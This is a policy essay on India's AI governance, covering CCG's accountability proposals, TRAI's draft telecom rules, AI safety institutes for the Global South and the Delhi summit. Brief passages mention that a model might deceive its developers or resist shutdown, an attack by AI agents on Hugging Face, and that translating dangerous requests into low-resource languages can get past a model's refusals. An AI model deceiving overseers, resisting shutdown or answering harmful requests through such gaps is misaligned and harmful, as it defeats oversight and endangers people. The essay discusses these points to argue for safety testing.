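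Kakkar and Singh accept much of the objection. They think Indian consumer and product liability law is relevant to many uses of AI, and they ask for a detailed study of how well it would work. Their main answer is that a defect can be hard to prove. Someone injured by a driverless car may have to show that it had a defect and that the defect caused the injury. If even the developers cannot fully explain what the software did, the victim has little chance of proving this in court. Kakkar and Singh suggest adapting the burden of proof, which could mean making the manufacturer show that the car was not defective. They also want the law to settle whether an AI system is a product or a service, and to define who counts as its developer.

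In other words, a victim may lose even when the law's categories fit the case. This argument is convincing, but Parliament could fix the problem by amending the Consumer Protection Act, without any central principles on AI. Kakkar and Singh also claim, more boldly, that the harms of AI go beyond tort, privacy and consumer law, but they do little to support this.

The pension example supports CCG's case better than the car example does. The widow has bought nothing, so consumer law is unlikely to help her. She could go to the High Court, but she would have to find a lawyer while living without her pension, and the judges might well look only at her case. An audit could find the problem in the remote villages before anyone lost a payment. Existing law can deal with many AI harms once somebody has proved them, and CCG's tools are most valuable for harms that the victims cannot see.

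### The telecom regulator's draft

In July 2023, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) recommended a central, independent statutory authority to oversee responsible AI and regulate its uses (TRAI, 2023). Its chairman later said the government was reviewing the recommendations, according to *TRAI's AI recommendations under government review*. The national Guidelines of 2025 instead left enforcement with sector regulators, as the Press Information Bureau (2025) made clear that December.

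On 30 October 2026 TRAI published draft guidelines for telecom companies. TRAI said it aimed to apply the national Guidelines consistently in the sector, according to IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026). CCG had asked for roughly this arrangement, with sector rules beneath national principles, although there is no sign that TRAI took the idea from CCG.

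| | Kakkar and Singh, 2020 | TRAI's draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | Central registration, for particularly sensitive sectors | Sign-off by a designated officer for every system |
| Checks before use | Safety assessment, bias checklist, five-stage audit | Validation, conformity and impact assessments |
| Incidents | Shared reports on serious privacy or security breaches | Company records all incidents and reports the worst to TRAI |
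| Complaints | Ombudsperson or guided process | Company complaints process and a database of harm to users |

Companies would have to rate each system as high, medium or low risk. Kumar (2026) explained in *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms* that software that manages network traffic could be high-risk because a mistake might cut off an area's mobile service, while a chatbot for routine queries might rank lower. A committee under a senior executive would review the systems at least once a year.

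TRAI is clearer than CCG was about vendors. Operators would be directly answerable for anything that goes wrong with their AI, including AI they buy, according to Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026). They would also have to reassess a system before modifying it, according to EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026). That would help with outdated test results if a vendor's update to the underlying model counts as a modification.

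In September, TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, had also asked whether services could continue if an AI-dependent function became unavailable, according to The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026). CCG's tools deal mainly with systems that make bad decisions, but a network operator also has to plan for systems that stop working.

The draft has some of the same weaknesses as CCG's design. The officer who approves a system works for the company that wants to use it, and neither EconoTimes nor Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory* mentions an outside audit or a penalty. Free Press Journal also noted that TRAI has not yet defined its four severity levels or set reporting deadlines. These choices could determine which incidents are reported to the regulator. Suppose fraud-detection software wrongly blocks one customer's number,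 and she can no longer receive the codes she needs to use her bank account. If TRAI measures severity by the number of customers affected, her case will stay in the company's database.

TRAI took comments until 27 November and has not set a date for a final decision. Telecom companies are not currently bound by any of these duties.

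## AI safety institutes and the Global South

An audit of a system in one place is a poor guide to how it will behave elsewhere. Kakkar and Singh made this point in 2020, and much of CCG's later work on AI develops it.

### Systems that move between countries

In the AI Stack submission, Kakkar and Singh expected India to import AI systems from the United States, the European Union and China. They also expected India to export AI systems, because NITI Aayog wanted the country to be an "AI Garage" that developed systems for 40% of the world. In both cases, people would be using systems in settings the developers had not built them for, so Kakkar and Singh asked for Indian standards and procedures to check that such systems are safe in their new settings.

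Suppose American fraud-detection software treats several bank accounts opened from one phone as a sign of crime. In an Indian village, it would flag all five members of a family that shares a phone. An Indian firm could make a similar mistake by selling another country welfare software that relies on a national identity number many people there don't have. In either case, the regulator in the seller's country would probably notice nothing wrong.

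Shared phones and dozens of languages are a more convincing reason for local rules than some that people give, because they change how well a system works. The industry experts in Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026) wanted an Indian framework distinct from American and European ones to deal with problems such as deepfakes and cyberattacks, but every country has those problems.

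A whole country can still be too large a unit for assessing safety. The hypothetical pension software failed in remote villages but worked well elsewhere in the same state, and certifying it as safe for India would have hidden this failure. Governments can also use local context as an excuse. A ministry that dislikes a foreign rule on facial recognition can always claim that its circumstances are different. It should have to show how those circumstances change the system's performance or the harm it does.

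### CCG's advice to new institutes

Britain and the United States announced their state-backed AI safety institutes (AISIs) in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, by the American think tank IAPS, groups these two with Japan's as technical government institutions. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to form an international network. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) lists the ten as Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. None is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

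CCG wrote *Exploring AISIs for the Global South* (2025) for countries that were still setting up AI safety institutes (AISIs). "Global South" loosely refers to Africa, Latin America and much of Asia. CCG compared existing and planned institutes in 11 jurisdictions: Britain, France, the EU, China, India, Japan, Singapore, the United States, Canada, Brazil and Kenya. Its criteria included each institute's governance structure, objectives and functions. It chose the jurisdictions to represent different regions and include the major ones in each, according to Konrad Adenauer Stiftung's *AI Safety Institutes in the Global South*.

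Seven of the 11 jurisdictions studied are rich. This is hard to avoid because rich countries had built most of the institutes, but it leaves Kenya as the only example from Africa and Brazil as the only one from Latin America. China's example doesn't apply well to either region because it has far more money and computing power.

CCG found that countries in the Global South may not be able to fully copy existing AI safety institutes. They often have less money and technical capacity, and they face local risks such as bias and low digital literacy. They also have little representation in international work on AI safety, which affects how their institutes function and which partners they can find.

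CCG also worried about a global shift in AI governance from safety towards innovation. Britain and the United States had both dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names earlier that year. A new name doesn't prove that an institute's work has changed, but a government using these institutes as a model would want to know whether it had.

CCG recommends that new institutes adapt to local and regional conditions and give groups outside government a real part in running them. It also calls for more representation for the Global South and strategic use of technical and financial resources. Stated this generally, the advice would suit almost any new public body, whereas the hard decision for a country that can afford 20 staff is which tests to leave to others.

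In a companion report, *Operationalising AI Safety: A Lifecycle Approach*, CCG treats AI safety as "socio-technical", meaning that it depends on the people and institutions around a system as well as its technical performance. The report sets out the risks at each stage of a system's life and the laws and other controls that apply to them. This extends the staged approach to accountability in the 2020 submission.

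### What a small institute can test

A small institute can do useful work on frontier models, the most capable models that exist, but only for some risks.

| Test | What the institute needs |
|---|---|
| Whether a public model refuses dangerous requests in local languages | Ordinary paid access and native speakers |
| Whether a system that a ministry is buying works on local records | Local data and a contract that permits testing |
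| Whether a downloadable model can help with a cyberattack | Computing power and security specialists |
| Whether an unreleased model can do so | All of that, plus the developer's permission |

The first test takes little work. If an institute writes 500 dangerous requests and translates them into 20 languages, it will have 10,000 answers to check. At five minutes each, that takes about 830 hours, or a month's work for five people. The institute might find that a model refuses 98% of the requests in English but only 70% in Bhojpuri, and the developer could then fix the problem.

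The last test requires a company's cooperation as well as money. For example, Anthropic has highly restricted access to its model Mythos, so an outside institute can test it only if Anthropic agrees. India's large market gives it some bargaining power with such companies, but most countries in the Global South have much less.

AI safety institutes in the Global South could get further by working together. Researchers and officials launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the February 2026 summit in Delhi to address the region's weak representation in AI safety governance, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*. Such a network could divide languages among its members and approach developers jointly.

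### India's own institute

Official accounts differ on whether India's AI safety institute exists yet. In January 2025 the government announced that it would set one up on a "hub and spoke" model (IndiaAI, *India Takes the Lead*, 2025). The hub would be part of the IndiaAI Mission, and universities and companies would carry out projects for it.

When IndiaAI invited partners to apply that May, it wrote that the institute "has been established". Each partner would create its own cell, and the institute would divide the technical work among them. The institute's mandate covers Indian tools and benchmarks for reducing AI risk, guidelines specific to India, training, and preparation for the next generation of AI systems. The Press Information Bureau later listed it among the new institutions under the national Guidelines. In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described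 it as already at work.

On 7 October 2026, Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, spoke of the "formal constitution" of India's AI safety institute as still to come. He said 13 safety projects were already in place and more would follow once the institute was formally constituted, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). Less than a week earlier, the Hindustan Times had published an opinion article headlined *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026).

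The most likely explanation is that officials had been using the name for a set of funded projects. These projects may well produce good tools, but a collection of research teams is badly placed to negotiate with a foreign developer or to tell a minister within a week whether a new model is dangerous.

Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark", meaning a standard set of tests for comparing models. His claim is too sweeping if academic tests for caste bias count as benchmarks. But the institute's mandate has included benchmarks since 2025, so it is reasonable to ask when it will produce the first one.

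The institute's design follows CCG's advice only in part. IndiaAI opened the call to universities, companies, trusts and government agencies, but it required applicants to have technical expertise in AI and the necessary infrastructure. A group that helps people who have lost their pensions would probably not qualify, although it might be the first to hear that the software was making mistakes.

### MAP-AI and the Delhi summit

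CCG and the Global Network Initiative started MAP-AI to give academics and civil society more influence over AI governance. "Multistakeholder" in the project's full name means that governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups all take part. The project first focused on the India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. CCG pointed out that the earlier hosts were the UK, South Korea and France, and that India was the first from the Global South.

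Global Network Initiative's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities* lists seven meetings that the partners held beforehand: Oslo in June 2025, Buenos Aires in October, Cape Town, New Delhi and Barcelona (twice) in November, and Geneva in December. The New Delhi meeting was the launch of CCG's report on safety institutes. Four of the seven were in Europe, which is an odd balance for this project, though at least one of those four was a session at a conference the partners did not organise.

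Shivani Mago and Shreya Tewari wrote up the discussions in CCG's *Insights Document*. They stress that access to AI models does little for people who lack electricity, an internet connection or any say in how others use AI on them. They also call for fair pay and social protection for the gig workers who label training data, and for investment in languages that AI systems handle badly. They write that developers should involve affected communities early, because consulting them only after deployment makes a system less legitimate and less effective.

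They argue that academics and civil society groups from the Global South often get to comment without influencing the agenda or the result. Teachers, health workers and farming specialists are often missing altogether, as are the translators whose work shapes multilingual datasets.

Mago and Tewari also suggest that safety institutes could help identify harm to workers and strengthen workforce skills. But CCG's own research found that institutes in the Global South will be short of resources. A labour ministry already has inspectors who can visit a data-labelling firm, so an institute with 20 staff would do better to advise them than to take over their job.

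About 300 academics and civil society participants came to a forum on 16 February, and more than 400 people from over 55 countries came to the main event the next day. The partners helped 52 civil society leaders, most from the Global South, attend the summit. The regional figures for the second day show how hard the imbalance is to correct. About 98 participants came from South Asia, 56 from Africa, 21 from Latin America and 15 from South-East and East Asia. About 71 came from North America, roughly as many as from Africa and South-East and East Asia combined.

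The Global Network Initiative believes that a year of talks with Indian officials made them more open to outside participation. It also reports that MAP-AI contributed to two of the summit's expert groups and helped shape the industry's voluntary commitments on multilingual AI. The commitments are the clearest example it gives of MAP-AI affecting the summit's results, but companies can abandon them at any time.

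The Initiative also wrote that the forum made room for conversations "largely absent from the main Summit proceedings". Civil society's own event was well attended, but by MAP-AI's standard, civil society participated without much power.

Narayanan and Danish (2026) judged the summit more favourably. In *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact*, a brief for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, they wrote that the summit showed how those countries' priorities can enter global discussions. Both accounts can be true, because a summit can give the Indian or Kenyan government a larger role while doing little for people in those countries who disagree with their government.

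In *Mapping Faultlines*, a more candid account of the two days in March, CCG staff wrote that no consensus had emerged (Jabeen, Choudaha and colleagues, 2026). Panellists warned against copying foreign laws and doubted that the European, American, Chinese or Brazilian approach would transfer easily to Nairobi or Dhaka. Industry representatives wanted international standards to be more alike. They put the burden of regulation at 30 to 40 percent for digital sectors in some jurisdictions, though it is not clear what this is a percentage of.

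The disagreement over whether each country should write its own AI rules is real. If every country writes rules to suit its own context, a small Kenyan company that sells in ten countries has to satisfy ten regulators, and a large American competitor can more easily afford the lawyers. As a compromise, countries could agree on how developers test systems and report the results, while each supplies its own test data. The Kenyan company would then fill in one form, but it would still have to show that its product worked in Bengali before selling it in Dhaka.

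### Present harms and existential risk

In MAP-AI, Mago and Tewari argue that focusing too heavily on existential risk, the danger that AI could cause human extinction or an irreversible global catastrophe, or on other long-term risks should be "complemented" by tracking and responding to the harms that people already suffer, above all in the Global South. They do not dismiss existential risk, and they add that understanding today's inequalities can inform strategies for longer-term risks.

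This is a reasonable position, but it leaves open how an institute should divide its budget between the two kinds of risk. An institute could spend 90% of its money on either one and still claim to follow the advice.

Leaving frontier risks to the countries that build frontier models would also be a mistake. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) makes this case. If a model developed in California helps criminals break into hospital networks, a hospital in Nairobi with old software and no security team may suffer more than one in London. If someone used a model to start a pandemic, the disease would also spread across borders.

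Indian officials have begun to treat foreign models as a domestic concern. Shrivastava cited Mythos, and an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, as reasons for proper regulation and guardrails. MeitY also gave advanced models as its reason for delaying its consultation paper, Hindustan Times reported.

Some local tests help with both kinds of risk. If a model's safeguards are weak in Bhojpuri, a Bhojpuri speaker may get harmful medical advice today. Someone in Europe could also translate a request for help with a biological weapon into Bhojpuri and get an answer the model would refuse to give in English. An Indian institute that found this weakness would help protect people both in India and abroad.

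But a test of refusals can't show whether a model would deceive its developers or resist being shut down. For those dangers, most countries will have to rely on tests that a few companies and rich governments run. This gives them a practical reason, in addition to fairness, to want the representation that CCG recommends. A government that belongs to the network has a better chance of seeing the results before a model reaches its citizens.

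### Whether India can speak for others

CCG's leaders are wary of the term "Global South". In *Unique opportunity for India to cement new global model of AI governance* (Hindustan Times, 2026), Mohan and Kakkar complained that global discussions often treat the Global South as a monolith. At the MAP-AI events, one speaker called it a position rather than a place, and panellists described it as a category that outsiders impose on very different countries. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) sorts the countries into types by their capability gaps. One type includes Pacific island and Caribbean states.

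The term "Global South" is still useful for describing who was missing from the Seoul statement, and countries with little bargaining power have good reasons to negotiate together. But the term is much less helpful for designing an institute, because India can fund 13 safety projects and has some hope of an answer when it asks a developer for access, while a Pacific island state may need a neighbour's institute to do its testing.

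In the same article, though, Mohan and Kakkar wanted India to "carve out space for the Global South" and promote a "third way" in AI governance. Indian officials make similar claims. In late September 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety and incidents. Shrivastava responded that India, as "one of the leaders of Global South", should help shape safety rules, along with other countries. This is a good argument for including India, but it doesn't mean that Kenya and Brazil have agreed to let India represent them.

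India's government also differs from CCG on how participation should work. Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, told a UN meeting in Geneva in July that the Global South must close its capacity gaps before it can participate meaningfully in AI governance, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). Taken literally, this would make the poorest countries wait while others wrote the rules. CCG wants affected people involved early, including those with no technical training.

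The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, and the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a research group in Washington, have both criticised India's record at home. This matters because India is offering itself as a model. It has no general AI law, and in August the Supreme Court closed a case about high-risk government systems without ordering ministries to disclose those systems. Mohan and Kakkar had warned about inscrutable decisions in public welfare and the lack of ways to challenge them.

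None of this disqualifies India from hosting a summit, since the earlier hosts had flawed records too. But speaking for people whom AI has harmed in other countries is a bigger claim, and India could make it more credibly if its own citizens could find out which systems their government uses on them.
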